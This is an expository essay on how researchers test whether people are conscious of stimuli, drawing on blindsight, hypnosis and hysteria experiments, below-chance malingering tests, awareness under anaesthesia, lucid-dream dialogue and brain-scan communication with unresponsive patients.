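Faces, which people may process in a special way, do not appear to be an exception. In *Thresholds for detection and awareness of masked facial stimuli* (2015), Heeks and Azzopardi briefly showed 12 people happy, angry or fearful faces, followed by a pattern that made them hard to see. They measured sensitivity in forced-choice and yes/no tasks and found no significant difference in 47 of 48 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 48 tests at the usual 5% level, so the single one they found is weak evidence of a real difference.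 The other 47 results make a large, general gap like GY's unlikely, though they do not prove that the sensitivities were equal.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge small misalignments between lines that appeared for as little as one to three milliseconds or were immediately covered by another pattern. They measured visibility with a bias-free task. Some results suggested perception without awareness. The team found no conclusive evidence of it, even though Michel had earlier argued against Phillips that such perception is possible.

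*Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024) reports that people could identify a brief "prime" shown before a target better than chance, even when they rated its visibility zero. Primes that people said they saw affected both their fast and their slow responses to the target, while primes they rated zero affected only the fast ones. The experimenters conclude that the two kinds of prime were processed differently. This is better evidence than correct guesses alone, which may have come from people who saw something but were too cautious to say so. However, a weak conscious impression might also fade before a slow response.

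### Recent evidence from patients

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) compared three measures in eight people with blindness caused by brain damage: what they said they saw, how well they did on a visual task, and how their eyes reacted. The measures agreed in six patients, three of whom showed signs of vision in the blind field on every measure and three on none.

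The other two patients show how a single measure can mislead. One reported seeing things in his blind field, and his pupils reacted, but he detected only 6% of the targets. He said red looked greyish to him, which made the red targets hard to tell from the colourless distractors. Going by the task alone, the researchers would have counted him as unaware. The other patient rarely reported even a slight shadow in her blind field. Yet after a stimulus there, she blinked less and made fewer tiny eye movements, as she did after one in her good field. Her case looks more like blindsight, but these reactions were involuntary, so they could occur without any judgement about the stimulus.

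Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether blindsight is unconscious. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* takes seriously the idea that it is weak conscious vision, partly because it seems to disappear when patients answer on graded scales such as the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Michel and Lau had already questioned one such study, in which a patient reported awareness more than half the time but scored at chance on four of the five tasks. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026) describes blindsight as probably the most spectacular demonstration of unconscious perception. It cites TN, a patient who was blind on both sides but avoided obstacles as he walked down a corridor.

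Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus* that no experiment will end the dispute until researchers agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. Better experiments can still narrow the dispute. For example, if patients can learn to reverse their guesses or to bet more on the right ones, it will be harder to maintain that they have no conscious information about the stimulus.

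### Asking about hearing and asking about the clap

Gurney asked his subjects whether they heard a clap, not whether there was one. A subject who hears nothing can still guess whether there was a clap, just as GY guessed whether there had been a target when Azzopardi and Cowey told him to. If such guesses can draw on unconscious information, even a very high d′ does not show that the subject heard the claps. A "yes" to Gurney's question is better evidence because the subject is also reporting his own experience. To make the difference explicit, the experimenter can first ask whether there was a clap and then ask whether the subject heard it or was guessing.

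Timmermans and Cleeremans explain in *How can we measure awareness?* (2015) why neither forced choices nor reports are a perfect measure. An ideal measure would pick up everything a person is conscious of and nothing else. A forced choice may also pick up unconscious information, while a report may leave out things the person was conscious of but unsure about. Some researchers avoid the first problem by defining awareness as the ability to tell stimuli apart, but that definition rules out blindsight, so no experiment could count for or against it.

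The experimenter should therefore check "no" answers as well. If a subject says "no" after every clap, the experimenter can ask him on other trials which of two intervals contained a clap. A score near chance over several hundred trials suggests that he did not hear the claps. A high score doesn't settle whether he heard them faintly or not at all.

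## Conflicting answers from one person

A false "no" can still show that the person registered the stimulus. The French psychologist Pierre Janet got such answers when he examined patients with hysteria, a diagnosis doctors then gave to people with numbness, paralysis or blindness that nerve damage did not explain.

### A "no" at the right moment

In *The Major Symptoms of Hysteria* (1907), Janet describes a patient he calls Is., who was numb on her right side. To check the numbness quickly, he asked her to say "yes" when she felt something and "no" when she did not. He hid her eyes behind a screen and pinched her at irregular moments, several times on one side before moving to the other. She always said "yes" when he pinched her on the left and "no" when he pinched her on the right. A man called Pasq. did the same until he noticed how odd his answers were. Once he tried to answer attentively,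 he stopped saying "no" to pinches on the numb side.

Gurney asked his question on every trial, so a subject who had heard nothing still had something to answer. Janet asked nothing before each pinch, so a patient who registered nothing on her right side would have stayed silent when pinched there, not knowing it was time to speak. If Janet had said "Now?" each time, a numb person would naturally have answered "no", and that answer would have shown nothing.

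Is. may have had other cues. A pinch can tug on skin that still has feeling, and the examiner's sleeve can make a noise. She may also have felt something dull, as people do when they press a lip numbed by a dentist, and said "no" because it did not feel like a proper pinch. In that case she was only partly numb, and her answers did not really conflict.

Another of Janet's cases makes complete numbness harder to believe. The patient had paralysed legs and no feeling anywhere on her skin. When Janet treated her legs with electricity, the muscles contracted strongly whenever he touched them with the electrode. Then he noticed that the wires had fallen off and that he had been applying bare pieces of wood. He agreed that habit or suggestion could explain the contractions, but not why they occurred at the moment of contact when the patient's head was turned away.

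### The circle-touch test

Hypnotists later turned Janet's procedure into a test of hypnosis. The hypnotist draws a circle on the subject's hand, suggests that the skin inside it has no feeling, and asks the subject to say "yes" when he feels a touch and "no" when he does not. In *Hypnotic Tactile Anesthesia*, Tataryn and Kihlstrom (2017) trace the test to Janet and attribute its use for catching people who fake hypnosis to the American psychiatrist Martin Orne. Orne credited Harry Arons, a lay hypnotist, with the first printed description of the circle version, in 1967.

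Someone who is faking is expected to spot the trap and say nothing when touched inside the circle, while a deeply hypnotised person is expected to say "no" without minding the contradiction. Eiblmayr found that two of ten deeply hypnotised subjects stayed silent inside the circle, compared with seven of ten fakers. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. A subject whose numbness is incomplete may also give a third response, "yes".

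Orne tried the test in 1979 on Kenneth Bianchi, a murder suspect who seemed to have a second personality under hypnosis. Bianchi apparently said "no" once and then fell silent when touched inside the circle. Orne at first took this as a sign of faking, but after reviewing the recording he decided that the result deserved little weight.

Tataryn and Kihlstrom measured how much feeling people lose under such a suggestion. They touched 40 students inside a circle on the palm with thin filaments, on about half of 30 trials, before and after suggesting numbness. A computer's beeps marked each trial, so a "no" was a sensible answer for someone who felt nothing. The ten least and ten most hypnotisable students answered as follows:

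| | "Yes" to touches, before | "Yes" to touches, numbness suggested | "Yes" to blanks, before | "Yes" to blanks, numbness suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least hypnotisable | 76% | 78% | 13% | 8% |
| Most hypnotisable | 74% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

The students also rated their confidence, and Tataryn and Kihlstrom used these ratings to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen touch would be rated closer to "definitely touched" than a randomly chosen blank. Among the most hypnotisable students, this chance fell from 0.84 to 0.68, where 0.5 would mean no ability to tell touches from blanks. Although these students denied almost three quarters of the touches, their ratings still distinguished touches from blanks to some extent.

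### Deaf and blind by suggestion

After a hypnotist suggests deafness, a subject may answer "no" to the question "Can you hear me?" Gurney had worried that a subject might say "yes" to this question out of habit, but habit would not explain a "no". Because the answer fits the question, the subject must have heard the question unless he read the hypnotist's lips. The hypnotist can strengthen the evidence by hiding his mouth and sometimes asking "Are you deaf?" instead. A subject who answers "no" to "Can you hear me?" and "yes" to "Are you deaf?" has distinguished between two questions that he says he cannot hear.

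Such a denial may be bad acting. In *The Nature of Hypnosis* (1959), Orne describes telling people that they would hear only his voice, then rubbing his fingers together beside one ear and asking whether they heard anything else. He expected subjects who had been slow to respond to earlier suggestions to move their heads slightly or not reply. An immediate, emphatic "no" from such a subject was typical of faking.

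Other tests look for a stimulus's effect on behaviour instead of asking the subject whether he perceives it. People find it hard to speak normally when they hear their own voice after a slight delay. According to *Hypnosis*, an overview of modern research, the delay also disrupts the speech of hypnotised people who say they cannot hear themselves. The overview also describes subjects who had accepted a suggestion of blindness and said they could not see a list of words with unusual spellings. The words still affected their results on a later spelling test.

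Studies have reached different conclusions about how much hearing people lose under suggested deafness, partly because they measured different things. In 1979, Crawford, Macdonald and Hilgard asked people to rate the loudness of tones and found that the suggestion lowered ratings most in highly hypnotisable people. But a subject can lower a rating without hearing any less. In 1982, Jones and Spanos used signal detection methods and found no significant loss of sensitivity.

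### The stroke that the subject leaves out

William James made a more ambitious argument from suggested blindness. The hypnotist draws a stroke on a blackboard and tells the subject that it is not there, and the subject reports an empty board. While the subject looks away, the hypnotist surrounds the stroke with others exactly like it. Asked what he sees, the subject points out all the new strokes one by one but omits the original. James reports that this happens regardless of the number or order of the strokes.

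The subject misses only the original stroke, so he must tell it apart from its neighbours in order not to see it. James concluded that the subject actively excludes the stroke, much as a person "cuts" an acquaintance in the street after recognising him.

In a further test, a prism in front of one eye makes the original stroke look double. The subject now reports one stroke, in the direction of the image displaced by the prism. He is therefore excluding only a stroke in a certain place, not everything that comes from that chalk mark.

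The argument shows that something in the subject distinguishes the stroke, but not that he is conscious of doing so. A program that deletes unwanted email has to distinguish it from other email, and nobody supposes that the program sees each message and then ignores it. The subject could also be playing along, since he saw where the first stroke was and could remember to leave it out.

James's example of a red cross is harder to fake, though it shows less. A subject who has accepted that the cross is invisible stares at a dot near it, then looks at a blank sheet and reports a bluish-green after-image. Someone who did not know about after-images would be unlikely to invent one in that colour. But after-images arise largely in the eye, so the report shows only that light from the cross had its usual effect there.

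### Writing what the speaker denies

Janet's patient Lucie gave two sets of answers at once. While she was hypnotised, Janet laid numbered cards in her lap and told her that after waking she would not see any card whose number was a multiple of three. When she woke, she counted only the other cards. Janet then had someone talk with her while he put a pencil in her hand and quietly questioned her. She wrote that the only cards in her lap were 12, 18, 9 and the other multiples of three. When he told her to pick up all the cards, she took these and left the rest.

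Neither answer was complete, but together they covered every card. The case is also better evidence than the blackboard of what a subject must take in to leave something out. A subject can omit a stroke just by remembering its position, but to exclude the number 18 she has to read it and know that it is a multiple of three. However, Lucie could have worked out which cards to exclude during hypnosis, when they were already in her lap.

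Janet called this the method of distraction. He found that patients deep in conversation would obey whispered orders and answer whispered questions without seeming to notice. He and others pressed the two points of a pair of compasses against numb skin. The patients said they felt nothing, yet signalled "one point" or "two points" by writing or hand movements as accurately as people with normal feeling.

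Gurney gave hypnotised people orders to carry out later, woke them and placed their hands on a planchette, a small wheeled board that holds a pencil. While they read aloud or did mental arithmetic, they wrote down the orders, how much time had passed and how much remained. When asked, they remembered nothing of the orders. Gurney's results suggested that someone can keep track of an instruction while sincerely denying any knowledge of it.

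James saw something similar in a healthy young man who could write with a planchette. When James pricked the writing hand, the man did not notice, but his hand wrote bitter complaints that James was hurting it. When James pricked the other hand, the man protested aloud but wrote that he had not been pricked. An examiner who only listened to the man, or only read his writing, would have concluded that one of his hands was numb.

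### Three explanations

James thought that these people had a second consciousness, cut off from the one that spoke. Most people assume that someone's experiences at any one time belong together. *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a driver at a red light who feels the warmth of the steering wheel and hears a song on the radio as parts of one whole. If James was right, Lucie's experiences did not all belong together, and her spoken "no" was true of only one part of her mind. James concluded that even a sincere denial of feeling does not prove that there was no feeling.

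Janet's account is similar. He held that his patients kept the elementary sensations but could no longer connect them with the self, so they could not say "It is I who feel". Tataryn and Kihlstrom favour a related modern theory, proposed by Ernest Hilgard, that hypnosis can separate the system that handles touch from the one that monitors and controls behaviour.

The conflicting answers could also come from unconscious processing, as most researchers think happens in blindsight. The writing and the omitted stroke would then show that the brain used information about the stimulus, but not that anyone experienced it. This explanation is most plausible for simple effects, such as the influence of unseen words on spelling. It is less plausible for written answers to new questions, which require the same flexible use of information that distinguishes a person from the sound-level meter. However,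 flexible answers may be unconscious too.

A looser criterion for saying "yes" could explain most of a result in Tataryn and Kihlstrom's second experiment that seems to favour unconscious processing. Under a suggestion of numbness, people scored higher at telling touches from blanks when they were instructed to guess (about 0.63 on the same measure) than when they were to say "yes" only if absolutely sure (0.57). The researchers suggest that guessers could draw on a vague feeling of familiarity. But people had only two buttons in each condition, and with two answers this measure rises when a very strict criterion becomes looser, even if sensitivity stays the same. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the change in criterion that the researchers reported would by itself raise the score from 0.57 to about 0.61.

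The most ordinary explanation is compliance. Subjects may work out what the experimenter expects and supply it, whether or not they admit this to themselves. Janet dismissed deliberate fraud, arguing that patients had nothing to gain from having needles stuck in their arms and that people in every civilised country had shown the same symptoms since the Middle Ages. The second reason is weak, because symptoms can spread by imitation. James describes the view that patients at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris copied the behaviour of earlier patients, which their doctors had come to think typical.

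Orne studied compliance by having some people fake hypnosis in front of an experimenter who did not know who was faking. Tataryn and Kihlstrom did this with ten highly hypnotisable students and nine who were hard to hypnotise, who did the faking. After a suggestion of numbness, the hypnotised students said "yes" to 24% of touches and the fakers to 17%. The measure of how well they told touches from trials without a touch fell to 0.64 for the hypnotised students and 0.67 for the fakers. The experimenter could not tell the groups apart.

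A second experimenter interviewed everyone after the fakers had stopped pretending. Eight of the ten hypnotised students described a real loss of feeling, such as a numb or tingling hand, but only one faker did. The interviews are the best evidence that the hypnotised students were not just acting. However, three hypnotised students said they had changed what they counted as a touch, including one who also described a loss of feeling. Fakers can give the same answers as hypnotised subjects, so the answers alone cannot show that someone is hypnotised, but this does not mean that the hypnotised students were faking.

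Orne did find one difference in behaviour between hypnotised subjects and fakers. He had subjects hallucinate his colleague in an empty chair while the real colleague stood behind them, then told them to turn round and say who was there. Most hypnotised subjects reported seeing the same man twice and were not much troubled by it. Only two of about 30 fakers acted as if they saw two images. The others reasoned that the man could not be in two places. Tolerating such contradictions could explain why a hypnotised person says "no" to a touch without noticing the contradiction, but it does not show whether he felt the touch.

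### Three answers about one light

The British psychologist Anthony Marcel found conflicting answers without hypnosis or hysteria. In an experiment he described in *Slippage in the Unity of Consciousness* (1993), people looked for a faint light and reported it by blinking, pressing a button and saying "yes". On some trials the same person's answers conflicted, for example when they blinked to report the light but didn't say "yes". Blinks were the most accurate and speech the least. The differences disappeared when Marcel told people to guess whether the light had come on instead of reporting whether they had seen it.

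We should expect some disagreement even if all three answers draw on a single impression. Suppose the light has a d′ of 1.5, and a person blinks when the impression is more than 0.5 standard deviations above the average for darkness but says "yes" only when it is more than 1.25 above. She will blink to 84% of the lights and say "yes" to 60%, so her answers will conflict on 24% of them. But she will never say "yes" without blinking. Conflicts in both directions would require, for example, criteria that vary separately from moment to moment or a separate impression for each kind of answer.

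Different criteria also fail to explain why one kind of answer was more accurate than another, if accuracy takes false alarms into account. Extra noise in the criterion for spoken answers could explain the difference, as Phillips supposed for GY's yes/no answers. The effect of guessing is harder to fit into a theory of two complete minds, because if each kind of answer came from its own consciousness, it is not obvious why an instruction to guess would make them agree.

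Marcel (1994) was wary of treating a split in performance as a split in consciousness. In a reply to the philosopher Susan Hurley, he discussed three patients who could make "higher or lower" judgements about items on opposite sides of the visual field but could not say whether the items were the same. Hurley had suggested that the patients' consciousness might be only partly unified. Marcel answered that the results might have little to do with consciousness.

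People can also fail to report an experience for ordinary reasons. The philosopher Tim Bayne notes in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* that a creature may be conscious of something but too distracted to report it. In Marcel's experiment, a participant might have taken longer to put a faint impression into words than to blink, and lost the impression before speaking.

### Scores below chance

A doctor who suspects that a patient can hear more than he admits needs a test that does not depend on his admitting it. Pankratz, Fausti and Peed proposed one in *A Forced-Choice Technique to Evaluate Deafness in the Hysterical or Malingering Patient* (1975). In a simple version, two lights flash one after the other on each trial, and a tone accompanies one of them at random. The patient has to say which light came with the tone, guessing if necessary. The same test works for numbness, with a touch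 in place of the tone.

A patient who hears nothing should be right about half the time. Someone who hears the tones but wants to seem deaf may choose the wrong light more than half the time, because he does not realise that a deaf person would get so many right.

If the patient is guessing, every sequence of right and wrong answers is equally likely. Ten trials have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. Only one has no right answers, and ten have exactly one, so the chance of getting at most one right is 11/1,024, or about 1%. For *n* trials, the chance of getting *k* or fewer right is:

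[C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* answers are right. With 100 trials, the results are:

| Right answers out of 100 | Chance of a score this low by guessing | Tones heard, if he always answers wrongly when he hears one |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18% | 10% |
| 40 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 35 | 0.18% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.004% | 40% |

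The last column assumes that the patient guesses whenever he does not hear the tone. If he hears 30 of the 100 tones and gets all of those wrong, he will get about half of the other 70 right, for a score of 35. That score is strong evidence that the tone reached him, just as a score of 65 would be, because his answers would rarely be wrong that often unless they depended on where the tone was. About two in every 1,000 patients who were only guessing would score that low.

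A score near 50 does not show that the patient is deaf, because anyone who understands the test can ignore the tones and pick lights at random.

A below-chance score alone does not prove that a patient meant to deceive. A patient with poor hearing who has misunderstood the instructions can also score below chance. GY did so when he had to say where a patch was not, and nobody thinks he was lying. If a hypnotised person can exclude a single stroke without knowing it, a patient with hysteria might avoid the tone in the same way. The score shows that information about the tone affected the patient's choices, whether or not he knew it.

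The doctor therefore needs other evidence of intent, such as a compensation claim together with signs that the patient hears well when he thinks nobody is testing him. She can also explain that a deaf person would get about half the answers right, then repeat the test. If his score rises from 35 to 50, he has probably changed his strategy, though a very suggestible patient might respond to the explanation without deciding to.

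## Answers from people thought to be unconscious

Heidenhain and Despine also judged consciousness by memory. Many of their hypnotised subjects recalled nothing on waking, and both men took this as a sign that the subjects had been unconscious. Doctors still use this method when they ask patients after surgery whether they remember being awake. Gurney preferred to question subjects during hypnosis, and the two methods can give opposite results.

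### Forgetting

Gurney replied with an example. A man reads an article, then takes a blow to the head and forgets the article. Nobody would conclude that he read it unconsciously, because a later blow could not change what reading it had been like.

Few people can say what they saw from a bus window last week, though they were conscious of it at the time. The argument from forgetting therefore rests on a false assumption, that people remember whatever they were conscious of. A more cautious version requires only that people remember something of a long conscious episode. That is usually true of healthy adults, but not after a concussion or a night of heavy drinking.

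A patient who correctly repeats what the surgeon said during the operation must have taken it in, and was probably conscious at the time. Forgetting is weaker evidence that a patient was unconscious, because common anaesthetics block new memories at lower doses than they need to remove consciousness. A patient given a dose between the two could be awake and remember nothing. Counting only the patients who remember may therefore greatly underestimate how many were conscious.

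The number of patients found to have been awake also depends on how doctors ask. About one in 20,000 reports it without any prompting, but interviewers who put a standard set of questions to every patient find one or two in 1,000.

### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

*General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can teach researchers about consciousness, distinguishes connected consciousness, in which a person is aware of the outside world, from disconnected consciousness, such as dreaming. Patients rarely remember either afterwards. Asking patients during the operation is difficult because anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient could be wide awake but unable to show it.

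The isolated forearm technique leaves one hand able to move while the rest of the patient's body is paralysed. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. The anaesthetist can then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call the technique the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

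Robert Sanders and colleagues used it with 260 patients in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). They gave the command shortly after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed, and five of those squeezed again to signal pain. None of the patients interviewed after surgery remembered anything from the operation, so a memory test would have missed all twelve.

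Earlier studies suggested that as many as 37% of patients might respond after a painful stimulus, but *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* describes its own much lower rate as conservative. With only twelve responders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

The rate was higher among younger patients, so Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues (2023) studied people aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. Patients who had received anaesthetic continuously up to intubation were less likely to respond. In a report by PAINWeek, Sanders called for urgent research into biological differences, particularly sex, that may affect how people respond to anaesthetics.

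Brain recordings do not yet solve the problem. *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (Gaskell, Hight and colleagues, 2017) reports that patients could still make voluntary hand movements while their brain waves showed a pattern typical of anaesthesia.

### What a squeeze means

Because "Squeeze my hand" is a command, Heidenhain could have explained a patient's squeeze without assuming awareness. He could have said that the word "squeeze" acts on the hand as "go" acted on his subject's legs, or that any loud voice makes a lightly anaesthetised patient's hand close.

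Lennertz and colleagues tested the second possibility by also speaking a nonsense sentence to the patients. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that some patients understood the command, but it does not rule out Heidenhain's first explanation, because the nonsense contained no familiar order.

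The question about pain is harder to explain as obedience, but the patient squeezes again for "yes" and does nothing for "no", so a "no" looks the same as having drifted off or not followed the question. A closer match to Gurney's test would use one squeeze for "yes" and two for "no". The anaesthetist could touch the patient's forehead on a random half of the trials and ask each time whether there had been a touch.

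Jaideep Pandit, an anaesthetist in Oxford, raised a different doubt in *Isolated forearm – or isolated brain?* (2013). Patients who squeeze on command hardly ever move the free hand on their own, but someone who woke during an operation and found that one hand still worked would surely wave it. Pandit therefore proposed a state between consciousness and unconsciousness, which he called dysanaesthesia. In this state, patients register some of what is happening and can respond when spoken to, but their sensations don't trouble them as they normally would.

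A conscious patient might lie still for other reasons. She may not realise that she can move one hand when she can move nothing else, and the drugs may reduce her initiative without removing awareness. The five patients who signalled pain are also evidence against the idea that such patients are untroubled. But Pandit's observation is a reason not to assume that every responder is fully awake and desperate to be noticed. The technique shows that a patient can respond to speech, but not how much of the ordinary experience of surgery she has.

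### Dreamers who answered questions

In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) questioned people while they dreamed. Sleepers can certainly be conscious in dreams, but they were long thought to be unable to converse. Four teams, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, worked with 36 people. They used lucid dreams, in which dreamers know they are dreaming, during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most muscles are paralysed but the eyes and parts of the face can still move.

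The experimenters and sleepers agreed on signals beforehand. An American dreamer, asked to subtract six from eight, answered by moving his eyes from left to right twice. A Frenchman with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly and often enter REM sleep quickly, answered yes/no questions by tensing the muscles he used for smiling or frowning. After waking, he said he had been at a party in his dream and had heard the questions from outside it, like the voice of a film narrator. Other dreamers heard the questions come from something inside the dream, such as a radio.

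The teams made 158 attempts to get an answer from people who had signalled that they were dreaming lucidly.

| Reply | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29 | 18% |
| Wrong | 5 | 3% |
| Unclear | 28 | 18% |
| None | 96 | 61% |

The dreamers were right in 29 of the 34 replies that the teams could read. Even if every question had been yes/no, guessing would do this well only about once in 50,000 attempts, and sums are harder to guess. The unclear replies call for some caution, because a scorer who knew the answer might read a doubtful twitch as correct and dismiss a wrong answer as unclear. But even if half of the unclear replies were wrong, correct answers would still outnumber wrong ones.

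The sums are particularly good evidence that the answers were not reflexes. Hearing "eight minus six" does not ordinarily cause two eye movements, and the dreamer could not prepare the movement before hearing the numbers. He had to understand the problem, solve it and express the result in a code he had learned while awake. His later report is also evidence that he was conscious of the question, which a correct answer alone would not establish.

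### Six questions at the bedside

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes but show no sign of understanding. Doctors call this the vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in the minimally conscious state show signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or obeying a command, but these signs come and go.

The standard way to tell these conditions apart is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020) explains that the scale has six parts, each with items ranging from a reflex to a response that requires thought. The higher communication items include six questions about what is happening in the room. In one set, the examiner asks "Am I clapping my hands right now?", sometimes while clapping and sometimes not. In the other, the examiner asks about touching an ear or the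 nose.

This is almost Gurney's experiment, except that the clap is easy to hear and the question is about the clap rather than whether the patient hears it. The wording is neutral and the right answer changes, so a patient who always says "yes" will fail. A patient must answer all six questions correctly to show what the scale calls functional communication, according to *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier, 2025). Doctors then consider the patient to have emerged from the minimally conscious state. The original criteria required a perfect score on two assessments in a row.

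Under this rule, a patient who guesses has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing an assessment, but many patients who understand the questions will fail. Someone who can answer such questions correctly 90% of the time will get all six right on only 53% of assessments, and on both of two given assessments in a row only 28% of the time.

A newer and faster scale includes a more lenient category, intentional communication, for patients who respond to at least three of five questions, even if their answers are wrong (Coma Science Group, 2022). The examiner starts with personal questions, such as whether the patient has children. If those seem too hard, the examiner can ask about the situation instead, for example "Am I touching your face?", once with a touch and once without.

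That rule makes sense for someone who is confused but trying to reply. But it would also give credit to a patient who nods automatically whenever a voice rises at the end of a sentence. Only correct answers to both versions of the touch question would distinguish that patient from someone who had felt the touch and understood the question.

### Conscious patients who fail

British researchers recently compared the scale's questions about touching the ear or nose with simpler tasks. They tested 12 people who were starting to communicate after a long disorder of consciousness, and tried to collect 50 responses per task from each person. In one task, the examiner held up a coloured tile or an everyday object and asked, for example, "Is this yellow?" or "Is this a cup?" In another, she showed the patient two tiles or objects and asked for one, as in "Show me blue".

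On average, the patients succeeded on 62% of the "show me" trials but only 37% of the yes/no questions about colours and objects. The questions about the ear and nose had the lowest average, and nine of the 12 patients did worst on them. The researchers partly blamed the wording. "Am I touching my ear right now?" is long, requires the patient to keep track of "I" and "my", and might sound like a question about the right ear.

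Most of the failures were silences, which the researchers counted as incorrect, so these low scores do not suggest that the patients were avoiding the right answer, as someone feigning deafness might. The researchers also checked recordings for accidental hints from the examiner, such as stress on a key word. They found hints in about ten of 750 responses, and the patients were right in only about three of those.

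The "show me" task is a good test of whether someone understands words, but it cannot simply replace the yes/no questions. One of the two tiles is always blue, so the patient never has to say that something is absent. A patient might also pass just by being strongly drawn to whatever matches a familiar word.

Other patients have also been plainly responsive and still failed yes/no questions. Nakase-Richardson, Yablon and colleagues followed 336 responsive people with brain injuries, and 75 of them (22%) never consistently answered such questions correctly. In a separate group of 144 people recovering from head injuries, those who were no longer confused always answered correctly when asked about their own names, but about a quarter of those who were still confused answered incorrectly on their first assessment.

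Aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, is a more serious problem. Aubinet and colleagues describe a study that tested fully conscious people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Half of them scored as minimally conscious. A patient who cannot speak may also have to learn a code, such as looking up for "yes" and down for "no", then remember both the code and the question while working out the answer. A patient who lost track of any of these would fail.

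### Imagining tennis

Some patients may understand every question but be unable to move in reply. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness in the five months since a car accident. While a scanner tracked changes in blood flow through her brain, they asked her at different times to imagine playing tennis, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, or to relax. The tennis instruction produced activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the house instruction produced activity in areas involved in navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Owen's team concluded that she was conscious and had decided to cooperate.

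Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, objected that the activity might have been automatic. Words about an action can activate the brain areas for that action even when the listener does not intend anything, and sometimes even when the listener is not aware of the words. The woman had heard "tennis" before one pattern of activity and "home" before the other. Nachev and Husain suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", which gives the opposite instruction using the same words.

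They also denied that her response showed a decision, because the experiment gave her nothing to choose between. If her brain had not responded, Owen's team would have concluded that she was unaware rather than unwilling to cooperate.

Greenberg (2007), in a comment with the same title, suspected that the last word of each instruction had triggered the brain activity. He proposed playing her the sentence "Sharleen was playing tennis", which mentions the game but contains no instruction. He also suggested asking her to imagine visiting her home after playing tennis. If the last word triggered the activity, her brain should respond as it did when she was told to imagine tennis, but if she understood the instruction, it should respond as it did when she was told to imagine her house.

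Owen's team answered that her brain activity lasted for the full half-minute until the instruction to relax, whereas a reaction to a word should fade quickly. Nachev and Husain had argued that this was not conclusive, because the blood-flow signal is slow. Their objection resembles Heidenhain's account of obedience, except that the response is a pattern of brain activity rather than a movement. Answering it well would require a task in which the same words led to different responses depending on what the patient knew.

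### One word for every answer

Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues designed such a task in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010). It works as follows:

1. The patient lies in the scanner and imagines hitting a tennis ball back and forth whenever a voice says "tennis", then rests when it says "relax". In a separate scan, the patient imagines moving around a familiar city or home. These scans show what each kind of imagery looks like in that person's brain.
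2. The experimenter explains that one kind of imagery will mean "yes" and the other "no".
3. The experimenter asks a question about the patient's life, such as whether his father's name is Thomas.
4. A voice says "answer", and the patient imagines whichever scene fits. The voice says "relax" after 30 seconds, and the two cues repeat several times during a scan of about five minutes.
5. An analyst who does not know the right answer compares the activity with the earlier scans and decides which kind of imagery it resembles more.

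The method gave the correct answer to all 48 questions that the experimenters put to 16 healthy people.

The experimenters also tried the imagery tasks with 54 patients in the vegetative or minimally conscious state. Five showed the expected activity, and further bedside examinations found some sign of awareness in three of these. The experimenters then asked six questions of one patient, a young man nobody had been able to communicate with at the bedside. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of them. It indicated "yes" when they asked whether his father's name was Alexander, which it was, and "no" when they asked whether it was Thomas. During the sixth scan, the relevant areas showed almost no activity, so the analysts could not read an answer.

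This is a much better test than the original tennis instruction. Every reply followed the word "answer", so neither that word nor its connection with tennis could have produced both patterns. The man also had a real choice, as Nachev and Husain had demanded. To produce the right pattern, he had to know his father's name, understand the question, remember an arbitrary code and keep imagining the chosen scene. He learned the code from an instruction rather than from hundreds of training trials.

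There is no obvious reason for a familiar name by itself to activate the areas for imagined tennis, or for an unfamiliar one to activate those for finding one's way, although his father's real name might well have set off activity that a stranger's name did not. Reversing the code halfway through would test whether the names alone caused the difference. If he was answering the questions, the same name should then lead to the other pattern.

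With so few questions, it is more reasonable to worry that the answers were correct by luck. If every scan had to match one of the two patterns, and did so at random, all five readable answers would be correct one time in 32. The evidence is stronger than that figure suggests, because random activity would not usually match either scene clearly, but a longer series of questions would still have been better.

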